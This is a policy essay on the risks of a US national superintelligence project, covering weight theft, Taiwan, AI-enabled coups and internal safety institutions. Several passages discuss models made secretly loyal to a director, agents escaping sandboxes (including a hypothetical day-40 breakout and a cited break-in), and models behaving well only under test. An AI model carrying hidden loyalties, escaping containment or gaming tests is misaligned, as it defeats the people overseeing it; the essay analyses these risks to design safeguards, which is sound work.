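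RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defined five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. Level 5 should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable intelligence services. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, Level 5 requires storing the weights on a completely isolated network, disabling most communication at the hardware level, inspecting devices regularly and formally verifying key components. It also requires hiding the small electrical and timing signals that a spy could use to work out what a computer is doing.

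A national mission without customers could keep its best model on an isolated network, which a company can't easily do while selling that model to millions of people. This is an advantage of a state project, but it comes partly from withholding the model from the public, which a company could also do if someone paid it to. Katzke and Futerman warn that isolation and surveillance would be expensive and might put off talented researchers.

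Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the methods used to produce them, because researchers can memorize those methods and share them. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese government uses family and financial ties to obtain information. Excluding all Chinese nationals would remove many loyal researchers along with any spies, and some of those excluded might take their knowledge to China.

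The Manhattan Project's military secrecy failed to stop spying by the Soviet Union, then a US ally, and a rival may be harder to stop. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, passed on information independently. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was largely a copy of the American design. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, which means spying saved it about two or three years. Scientists at Los Alamos discussed their work openly, which helped them work quickly but also helped Fuchs learn what his colleagues were doing.

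Stolen weights would be even more useful to a rival than the stolen bomb design was to the Soviet Union, which still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A country with stolen weights would have a finished model and need only chips to run it. But China is short of chips, so it could run fewer copies of the model than the United States and might fall behind again if those copies were doing AI research.

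Much of a mission's value could depend on security, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose companies have a four-month lead and an 80% chance of having their models stolen, a mission has an eight-month lead and a 30% chance, and theft cuts either lead to one month.

| | 80% chance of theft | 30% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month lead | 1.6 months on average | 3.1 months |
| Eight-month lead | 2.4 months | 5.9 months |

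Better security alone adds a month and a half to the average lead, while speeding up alone adds less than a month. *America's Superintelligence Project* likewise advises securing the laboratories before speeding up, because otherwise China benefits too. The government could do much of this security work without a crash programme. But if security succeeded and the lead grew to eight months, China would have more reason to consider sabotage.

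### What centralisation does to the target

Merging the companies would leave fewer buildings and networks to guard, so the government could protect each one better. But a single breach would be more damaging, because a well-placed spy might get every company's methods instead of just one's. Katzke and Futerman add that a highly centralised project would be more vulnerable to a single military attack.

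Sabotage could also make theft easier. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes a mission that has built one extremely secure data centre and then loses it to an attack. The mission must either stop or move to a less secure site, where spies can reach the model weights. Protecting the weights therefore requires protecting the building and its power supply. Linking several sites into one training run would make the mission harder to stop, but each site would need the same security, and spies would have more places to target.

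An attacker might also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. *America's Superintelligence Project* found that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could allow sabotage. It also says that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers and keep running even when the server is off. Replacing such suppliers would take years, so a rushed mission would have to install much of the equipment already available, along with any hidden faults in it.

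Remote sites appeal both to people who want to defend data centres and to people who want to keep them vulnerable. *America's Superintelligence Project* favours them because spies find it harder to approach unnoticed, while Hendrycks and colleagues favour them because a strike there would kill fewer people. But the two plans conflict over how well to defend the site. A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article wrote that states should preserve each other's ability to sabotage AI projects, and might agree to leave their computing centres unhardened. A hardened site would be safer from attack once it was finished, but China might attack during construction.

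*America's Superintelligence Project* recommends attack as well as defence. The former operators and officials interviewed for it thought that a mission could not be secure unless it also attacked its adversaries from the start, partly to disrupt Chinese AI projects. The paper accepts that this could lead to escalation, but argues that any American approach to superintelligence would provoke China anyway. If the United States followed this advice, China would know that the mission was hostile and would have less reason to limit its own sabotage.

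### Taiwan

China could slow an American mission without attacking American territory, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would defend the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

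Because of export controls, American companies buy far more advanced AI chips from Taiwan than Chinese companies can, so the United States would lose more computing power if a blockade or war stopped production at these factories. If a mission was pulling ahead, this imbalance would give Chinese leaders another reason to act against Taiwan and American leaders another reason to defend it.

The mission would keep the chips it already had, so a blockade would slow it gradually. Suppose effective compute had been growing fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier example. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency still grew threefold a year, a year's progress would take ln(15)/ln(3), or about two and a half years. A mission three months from superintelligence would then need about seven months, and a mission two years away would need almost five years. China would therefore gain most by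 acting early, long before it could be sure the mission would succeed. The delay may be shorter than this, since factories elsewhere would still make some chips, or longer, since researchers need chips to improve efficiency.

If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, it would also risk war with the United States, lose much of its foreign trade and cut off its own supply of Taiwanese chips. China is unlikely to take those risks because of AI alone. But a crisis could begin for another reason, such as a collision at sea or a political change in Taipei, and each government might then find it harder to back down because it thought the future of AI was at stake.

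Building chip factories in the United States, which Hendrycks and colleagues favoured, would make a mission less dependent on Taiwan. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, already produces advanced chips in Arizona. But replacing most of the island's capacity would take many years, and China might see that period as its last chance to exploit US dependence on Taiwan. Many Taiwanese also believe their factories give the United States a reason to protect Taiwan, and fear that moving production abroad would weaken that reason.

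## Secrecy and concentrated power inside the country

A mission could end in catastrophe if the people in charge used superintelligence to take power at home, even if they kept control of the AI and avoided a war with China. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race to superintelligence could itself end American democracy, although most advocates want a democracy to get there first. If a system could defeat any foreign army, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, and constitutional checks would depend on their goodwill.

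Some military advantages, such as a way to track Chinese submarines, wouldn't help a president dissolve Congress. But a superintelligence that could invent such a method could presumably also break into computers, run a propaganda campaign and do the work of civil servants, all of which would be useful in a coup.

### From one project to a seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies. Forethought says this is because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Advanced AI could remove that protection step by step.

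The process could begin with ordinary security, when a project restricts access to its best model because the model can design weapons or attack computers. As AI takes over the research, fewer people need access, but the director or the president can still demand unmonitored use in the name of productivity or national security. Eventually a few people might have millions of copies of the best model working for them, while everyone else, including Congress, has much weaker models.

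AI systems would replace engineers, officials and soldiers, and their designers would have to decide whose orders the systems follow. Forethought gives the example of military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. A director could also tell his AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those the army buys. Today this would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. It would be much easier if AI did the work and no outside auditor had tools as good as the project's.

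Once machines had replaced enough soldiers, a plotter would hardly need followers. He could give orders to machines set up to obey him, hack the others, or have automated factories secretly build new ones. He wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

A plot is far easier to hide if machines replace most of the people it needs. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If machines do all but ten of the jobs, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The first figure is too low, because real people don't decide independently and many soldiers wait to see which side is winning. But the difference would still be large.

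A president could also gain power without robots. With sole access to the best AI, he could plan unbeatable election campaigns, watch the public, prosecute opponents selectively and find legal grounds for emergency powers.

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the United States launches a national mission in 2030. Its director comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn superintelligence into a weapon, so he makes later AI systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has combat robots surround the White House. Many people would share his initial motive, and government ownership of the project does not stop him.

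Solving alignment wouldn't prevent any of this. If alignment failed without anyone noticing, the plotters might succeed with the help of AI that later overthrew them too.

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", but its argument assumes AI far more capable than today's. Coups that use loyal machines would also require governments or armies to have handed much of their work to AI. The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would choose whether to give power back to anyone else. With slower progress, rivals could catch up before the project had that choice.

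### One project or several

In a tentative 2024 analysis, Forethought compared one Western AGI project with several and found that they differed most clearly in how much they would concentrate power. Companies that compete for customers have a strong incentive to sell their best systems soon and cheaply, which spreads the benefits and the power. A single project would have no such incentive. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can work closely with one project more easily than with five. Competing companies share their models to survive. Congress could order a single project to share its models too, but a later government could reverse that policy.

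Several projects could also check each other's work. An auditor needs skills and tools close to the developer's, and under a monopoly nobody outside would have them. Suppose any one project's systems have a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to somebody. If one project supplies the whole army, there is a 5% chance that all the army's AI is compromised. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three are compromised is about 1 in 8,000.

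But the chance that at least one of the three is compromised is 14%, so having several suppliers makes a coup less likely only if one compromised supplier can't take over by itself. If a takeover would require two compromised suppliers, the chance is 0.7%. If one would be enough, because a few battalions of robots could seize the capital before the others reacted, three suppliers would be more dangerous than one. The army would have to divide its systems so that the other two suppliers' systems could stop those of any one supplier.

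Forethought was unsure how a merger would affect racing, since China might speed up in response. It was also unsure about security, because it expected a merged project's weights to be harder to steal but expected China to try harder and sooner. A merger might therefore do more to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

Forethought found it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad overall. Its best guess was "probably net bad" because centralising would concentrate power, though it was very uncertain. It leaned this way partly because its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thought misalignment much more likely, and expected a merger to reduce it, could accept the rest of the analysis and favour a single project. Forethought also thought that how well a project is designed matters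 more than how many projects there are.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) reached a similar view of concentrated power. They work at MIRI, which favours an international halt. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. "Lock-in" here means a harmful order that lasts, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Risk | US national project | Companies under light regulation | International halt |
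|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High | Low |
| Misuse, for instance by terrorists | Low | High | Low |
| War between great powers | High | Mid | Low |
| Harmful lock-in | High | Mid | Mid |

Barnett and Scher did not rate the risk of lock-in as low even under a halt. By their ratings, a national mission is better than the company race at keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, worse on war and lock-in, and no better on loss of control.

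### What classification does to warnings

Classification would make it harder to report a failure, whether a badly trained model or an abuse of power. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires the information. An engineer who noticed a model hiding its actions might not be allowed to tell a colleague on another team who had seen the same thing. METR published its findings about the break-in at Hugging Face, but on a classified mission, officials would first have to approve the release of such findings.

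Classification rules forbid officials to hide lawbreaking or mistakes. But outsiders can't easily enforce this ban, because they would have to know what officials had hidden.

An employee who wanted to report a danger would have few people to tell. Under a 1998 law, staff of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible and then passes it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A report that a model had attacked another computer would probably qualify as an urgent concern. A warning that the tests were too weak to justify the next training run could matter more, but it might count only as a difference of opinion.

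If Congress put the mission in the Energy Department, ordinary staff would have broader whistleblower protection. But no whistleblower law gives employees a general right to take secrets to a newspaper, and the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for each offence. A company employee who speaks out can lose his job and perhaps his shares, but he doesn't usually risk prison. A 2025 California law forbids large frontier developers to punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

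Courts often see very little of a secret programme. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report to protect military secrets, though no judge had read it. The report, which became public decades later, described an engine fire and poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment. The ruling became the basis of the state secrets privilege, which the government could use if an accident in an AGI mission injured someone.

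Legislators see more than judges do, but the defence secretary can restrict reports on the most sensitive military programmes to each party's senior member on the relevant committees. These members usually can't discuss the reports with colleagues or outside experts. For a superintelligence project, they would have to judge technical evidence that outside scientists had never seen.

A mission would have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help a thief or another developer's agent. But Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Deciding on those principles requires public debate, which a race leaves little time for.

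### Whether companies are safer

Companies can also concentrate power, and voters can't remove a chief executive. Forethought thinks that leaders of AI projects are the most likely to build secret loyalties into AI, and that company leaders might find it especially easy to demand AI that obeys them personally. An advocate of a mission can add that a federal agency has an inspector general, answers to congressional committees and employs civil servants whom the law protects from political dismissal, whereas a private company has a board that its founder may control.

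This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks private control is safe. If a company already had a monopoly on superintelligence, public control might be the only way to restore a check on its power. Today, however, a chief executive who planned a coup would have to defeat a government with police, courts and an army, and rival companies might help that government. A president who controlled a merged mission would already command the army and would have no competitors. The mission would therefore combine state power with control of the most advanced AI, which are now separate, even if everyone involved was more accountable than a chief executive is.

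The legal protections are also weaker than they look. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. A director who expected the same treatment might be slow to report a problem that would embarrass the president.

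### How oversight worked on a secret surveillance programme

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush approved a warrantless surveillance programme that shows how such checks can work in practice. It let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' international calls and emails, and records of many other communications, without the court orders that a 1978 law appeared to require. Its formal overseers included the Justice Department, a special surveillance court, an inspector general and two congressional committees.

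Few of the programme's overseers knew what it did. According to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early legal opinions, and his superior did not know about the programme. The presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew of it. The NSA's inspector general learned of it about ten months after it began. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it.

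The first effective check came from inside the government. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, decided that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis, and in March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve it. Bush renewed the programme without Comey's approval. Comey then prepared to resign, as did the director of the FBI and several other officials, and Bush agreed to change the programme, 29 months after it had begun. The public learned of it only after 50 months, in December 2005, when the *New York Times* published a story it had held for about a year at the White House's request.

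The bulk collection of phone records continued for another decade, with secret approval from the surveillance court. In 2009 the court found that the NSA had repeatedly broken the court's rules. The public learned of the collection in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Two years later, an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful and Congress ended it.

The checks worked in the end. Bush backed down, and nobody was using the programme to seize power. But the checks took 29 months, and a mission with an eight-month lead could finish superintelligence long before that. Bush gave way because he needed the people who threatened to resign. A president who got legal opinions and investigations from obedient AI would have much less reason to do so.

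### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

In 2026 the government tried to make Anthropic give up limits on military use of its AI, Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which drew on the company's court petition.

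The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did on 27 February and 3 March, after the talks failed. They declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, noted that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

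Both sides had a serious argument. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. Many people who dislike his methods would agree that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, found that the administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked the wider bans, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".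 On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

The court's majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon could apply the label because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might change the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

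The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Courts could show similar deference to a mission in a declared race with China.

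The case may not be over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

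The dispute tested one of Forethought's proposed safeguards against coups, which is for developers to write limits into their contracts with the government. Forethought argued that officials could not change such terms on their own. The Pentagon did not make Anthropic drop its last two limits, but it made keeping them expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company with less money, or one that relied on the Pentagon for most of its sales, might have given in.

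The dispute was about limits on use, so it does not show that the government would demand less testing or weaker containment. But if the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon could treat many restrictions inside a model as a supply-chain risk. For example, it might object to a model that refused to help a president defy a court, if the president's lawyers called the instruction lawful.

Anthropic could at least refuse, sue and keep selling to other customers. If a mission had merged the companies under state direction, the officials who wanted the limits removed could have ordered their removal, and the public might never have known the limits existed.

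## What a safe mission would need within its own institutions

Limits like Anthropic's would survive inside a mission only if the law let someone there refuse an order to remove them. Proposals for a safer mission mostly address who should have that power and what evidence they should demand before a training run goes ahead. But anyone with that power would often clash with a programme whose purpose is to be first, so the goal that Congress sets matters a great deal.

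### What would count as success

The congressional commission wanted the United States to race to AGI, a goal that makes every month of testing a setback. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, suggest that a government determined to gain a strategic advantage might at least aim at a specific capability. For example, a mission to protect American networks from cyberattack could stop once it had a system that could do this, whereas a mission to build superintelligence and then find uses for it would have to build the most dangerous system first.

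*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), by the economist Samuel Hammond, proposes a national project with safety research as its goal. The government would compel the leading companies to work together on alignment and would let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models. It would also sort AI development into tiers, much as governments sort biology laboratories by the danger of the germs they handle.

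| Tier | Work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Using or extending existing models | None |
| Orange | Building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, keep the weights closed |
| Red | The largest and riskiest training runs | Train only in secure government data centres, under official oversight |

Hammond wanted the government to train models far larger than companies could afford, including some it had reason to think were dangerous, so that researchers could study their faults years early. A few billion dollars might have bought that head start in 2023, when the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $200 million. That would not be enough in 2026, when four technology firms are spending more than $700 billion. A government that did build much larger models would also bring AGI closer. Hammond accepted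 that the project might leap to superintelligence, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions.

Hammond's tiers don't depend on that gamble, because the government could make companies do their largest training runs at secure sites without paying for even larger ones. But officials would have to keep revising the boundaries between tiers. Hammond suggested basing them roughly on computing power and expected the threshold to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 within three years to cover equally capable models.

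In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo programme as a model. They wanted the country to get good at using AI, with visible results in education, health care, government services and cyber defence. Their programme would pay for safety research, electricity and alternatives to today's AI methods. It would also set up local offices to help small businesses adopt AI, like the extension offices that teach American farmers new techniques. They thought a secret, military project would make the public distrust AI, as the association with nuclear weapons had made it distrust nuclear power. They also thought such a project might start a race that China could win, because China builds power stations and other infrastructure quickly.

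Delay does less harm under this goal. If a hospital gets a better model six months late, its patients lose six months of benefits, but nobody loses a race. But the argument depends on Chessen and Martell's view that AGI will be useful in many fields and won't be a "wonder weapon". Officials who expect a decisive military advantage won't accept a programme that shares its methods widely. The proposal also has no rule for stopping a dangerous training run.

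Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposed a more modest goal in Townhall in November 2026. He wanted the Genesis Mission to cure cancer before Trump's term ends, and developers to use at least 75% of their computing power to serve users. He cites an estimate that they now use less than 40% for this. The change would cut the share left for research from more than 60% to 25%. But if developers' total computing power grew 2.5-fold in a year, the amount available for research would return to its old level by the end of that year.

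### A board that can refuse

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a government project would need internally to be safe, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and borrowed arrangements from nuclear power, aviation and manufacturing. Her evidence for these arrangements is mostly that other dangerous industries use them, and few have been seriously tried in AI.

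Hastings-Woodhouse wanted Congress to set up a civilian board of technical experts that could approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power, or using a trained model for particular kinds of research inside the project. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, so it could stop a training run but not decide how to negotiate with China afterwards. She conceded that the line between safety and strategy is blurred, because fear of falling behind could affect how much risk the members accept.

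The Manhattan Project had nothing like this. In 1945 an Interim Committee advised the president on atomic energy. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. A closer model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department must answer the board's recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for civilian reactors and can refuse a licence. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board with the safety board's expertise and the commission's binding power.

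She would require more than a simple majority for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as restarting a run after a pause. On a five-member AI board with the same limit on party membership, a four-vote threshold would prevent the president's party from approving a run by itself.

Good members would be hard to find because many people who understand frontier models would already work for the mission, and a general background in machine learning is not enough. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR and from the defence agencies that test new weapons.

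The board would vote before a model's main training began, after it ended, before the mission's own staff used the model, and each time the model was to get access to more systems, data or computing power. For each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching because of the cold. They couldn't prove that the rockets' rubber seals would fail, and after NASA officials objected, the company's managers reversed the advice. A seal failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died. A safety case would have required NASA to show that the seals worked at that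 temperature, and it had no evidence that they did.

Evidence is easier to get for machines whose parts fail in known ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a severe meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's. If the board kept to the standard, it would have to stop the mission at some point and wait for better science. She accepted that her rules would delay AGI until then, so a mission that followed them would give up much of the speed its advocates want.

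### Auditors, risk estimates and early reports

The board could only judge developments it knew about. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report to it at regular intervals, whenever effective compute rises by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a prepared list. When she wrote, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, those tests are about three, six and eight months apart. Reports based on the capability list are meant to cover dangers that appear between compute thresholds. A team would have to report a capability well before it reached the level at which training must stop.

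Staff would also need a way to object to decisions. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees on a technical matter can take the dispute to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar procedure, in which a representative speaks for employees so that they can stay anonymous. Such a procedure would cover technical disagreements that the whistleblower law for intelligence staff may exclude.

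A specialised audit team would check whether people followed the rules and look for ways the safety methods could fail. Ordinary inspectors general can demand records and interview staff, but few of their employees could tell whether a model had deceived its testers. Congress could create a special inspector general for the mission, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have one team estimate risk and another manage it. People who have chosen a safety method, or who want a run to continue, may let that influence their estimates. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended a clear distinction between the two tasks but opposed putting them in separate organisations, because the staff might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate teams and suggests they meet weekly.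 Critics saw a similar conflict in the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. They complained that promotion had weakened regulation, and in 1974 Congress voted to split the commission up.

At each board vote, the risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, both for that step and for several steps ahead, because small risks add up. If the board accepted a 1% risk at each of 20 votes (four for each of five models), the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To keep the total down to 1%, the board could accept only about 0.05% at each vote. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI that precisely, but the trend could still be informative. If the team's estimate doubled from one model to the next, the board would have a reason to ask why.

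A division for geopolitical crises would follow China's progress and plan for emergencies, including a long American pause, a threat of war, the theft of the weights and an attempt by the mission's own leaders to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The missile gap shows how damaging such an exaggeration can be.

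She would also limit how much AI could speed up the mission's research. If automation made development 30 times as fast, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. A mission that obeyed the limit would give up part of the intelligence explosion its leaders might be counting on, so this may be the hardest of her rules to keep.

### Noticing that the whole strategy is failing

A board could approve every run on good evidence and still lead the country in the wrong direction. Barnett and Scher list questions a mission would have to answer to avoid this, including how to make sure its leaders believe a catastrophe could happen and say so explicitly. A director who thinks loss of control is science fiction will probably treat an alarming test result as an ordinary software fault.

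A commitment tied to test results names a result and the response to it before anyone runs the test. For instance, if a model can escape from its sandbox without help, training stops until the sandbox has withstood attacks from that same model. Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies often left their thresholds vague, and that Anthropic's policy in 2024 let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead. A single national project would have no domestic competitor to use as an excuse for lowering its safeguards, but it could still use competition with China.

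Researchers could study easier versions of the alignment problem to learn whether aligning superintelligence is too hard for the time available. Barnett and Scher give the example of jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into breaking its rules. If developers can't prevent that, they will probably also fail to instill more complicated safety properties. Auditors could also train models with hidden faults and see how many the safety team finds. If the team found six out of ten, the mission should assume that its tests miss many real faults.

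These signs are useful only if they can change the plan. Barnett and Scher argue that a racing mission will solve only the easiest problems, because people need time to notice problems as well as solve them. They want any mission to be ready to become a programme for halting dangerous AI worldwide. Hastings-Woodhouse comes close to this position. She says leaders should be willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly, and should pause on clear evidence alone that reliable tests won't be ready in time.

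### One training run, from alarm to restart

Suppose a mission is eight months ahead of China and its director has promised the president a date for superintelligence. On day 40 of a 100-day training run, monitoring software detects that an agent has reached a server outside its sandbox without permission.

OpenAI has a rule for this situation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agent could therefore have about an hour on the network. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop the run immediately. That person would call a duty officer, who would carry out the order and have no contact with the model, so it couldn't persuade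 the officer to leave it running. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

A saboteur could also stop the run, so longer stops would need approval from more senior people. False alarms would cause fairly little delay, since a hundred one-hour stops would add about four days to a 100-day run.

Within an hour, whoever stopped the run would send a short report to the auditors and the risk team. If they thought the danger was credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch would be told within several more hours. In its first year, the American government's long-standing CRITIC system for urgent intelligence cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But speed alone would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff got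 an alarm in time and let the run continue. In the invented case, unauthorised network access is on the mission's list, so staff have to report it even if they think it is harmless.

To restart the run, the engineers must show how the agent got out and that they have closed the route, which might take days. They must also search the records for earlier escapes and find out why the agent tried to escape. If the training had rewarded it for looking outside its sandbox, they would correct the task and retrain from a copy of the model saved before the behaviour began.

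Then the engineers test the repaired model. If they tempt it to break out in 300 independent tests and it never tries, the board can be 95% confident that it would try in fewer than 1% of similar cases. In a million training tasks, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 attempts. The upper limit at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so the engineers would need about three million to show that the rate was below one in a million. Even that would prove little if the model could recognise tests and behaved well only during them. The safety case would therefore also have to show that the sandbox holds when the model does try to escape.

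The auditors check the repairs, the risk team gives the board a new estimate, and the board votes. If this takes ten weeks and China hasn't paused, the American lead is now a little under six months. The crisis division tells the president how sure it is of that figure. If the board thinks the danger might last much longer, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the United States tell China about the pause, show it evidence of the dangerous capability if possible, and begin work on a treaty.

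If the mission is delayed by ten weeks, its promised completion date should also move by ten weeks. Otherwise the director would have to make up the time later, and the later safety tests would be the easiest thing to shorten. Congress could guard against this by setting a minimum length for those tests in law without setting a completion date.

### What exists already, and what is binding

The closest thing to these arrangements is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduced much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use and to ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the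 monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it created no new regulatory requirements. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems, but none of the four commitments requires a company to stop a training run.

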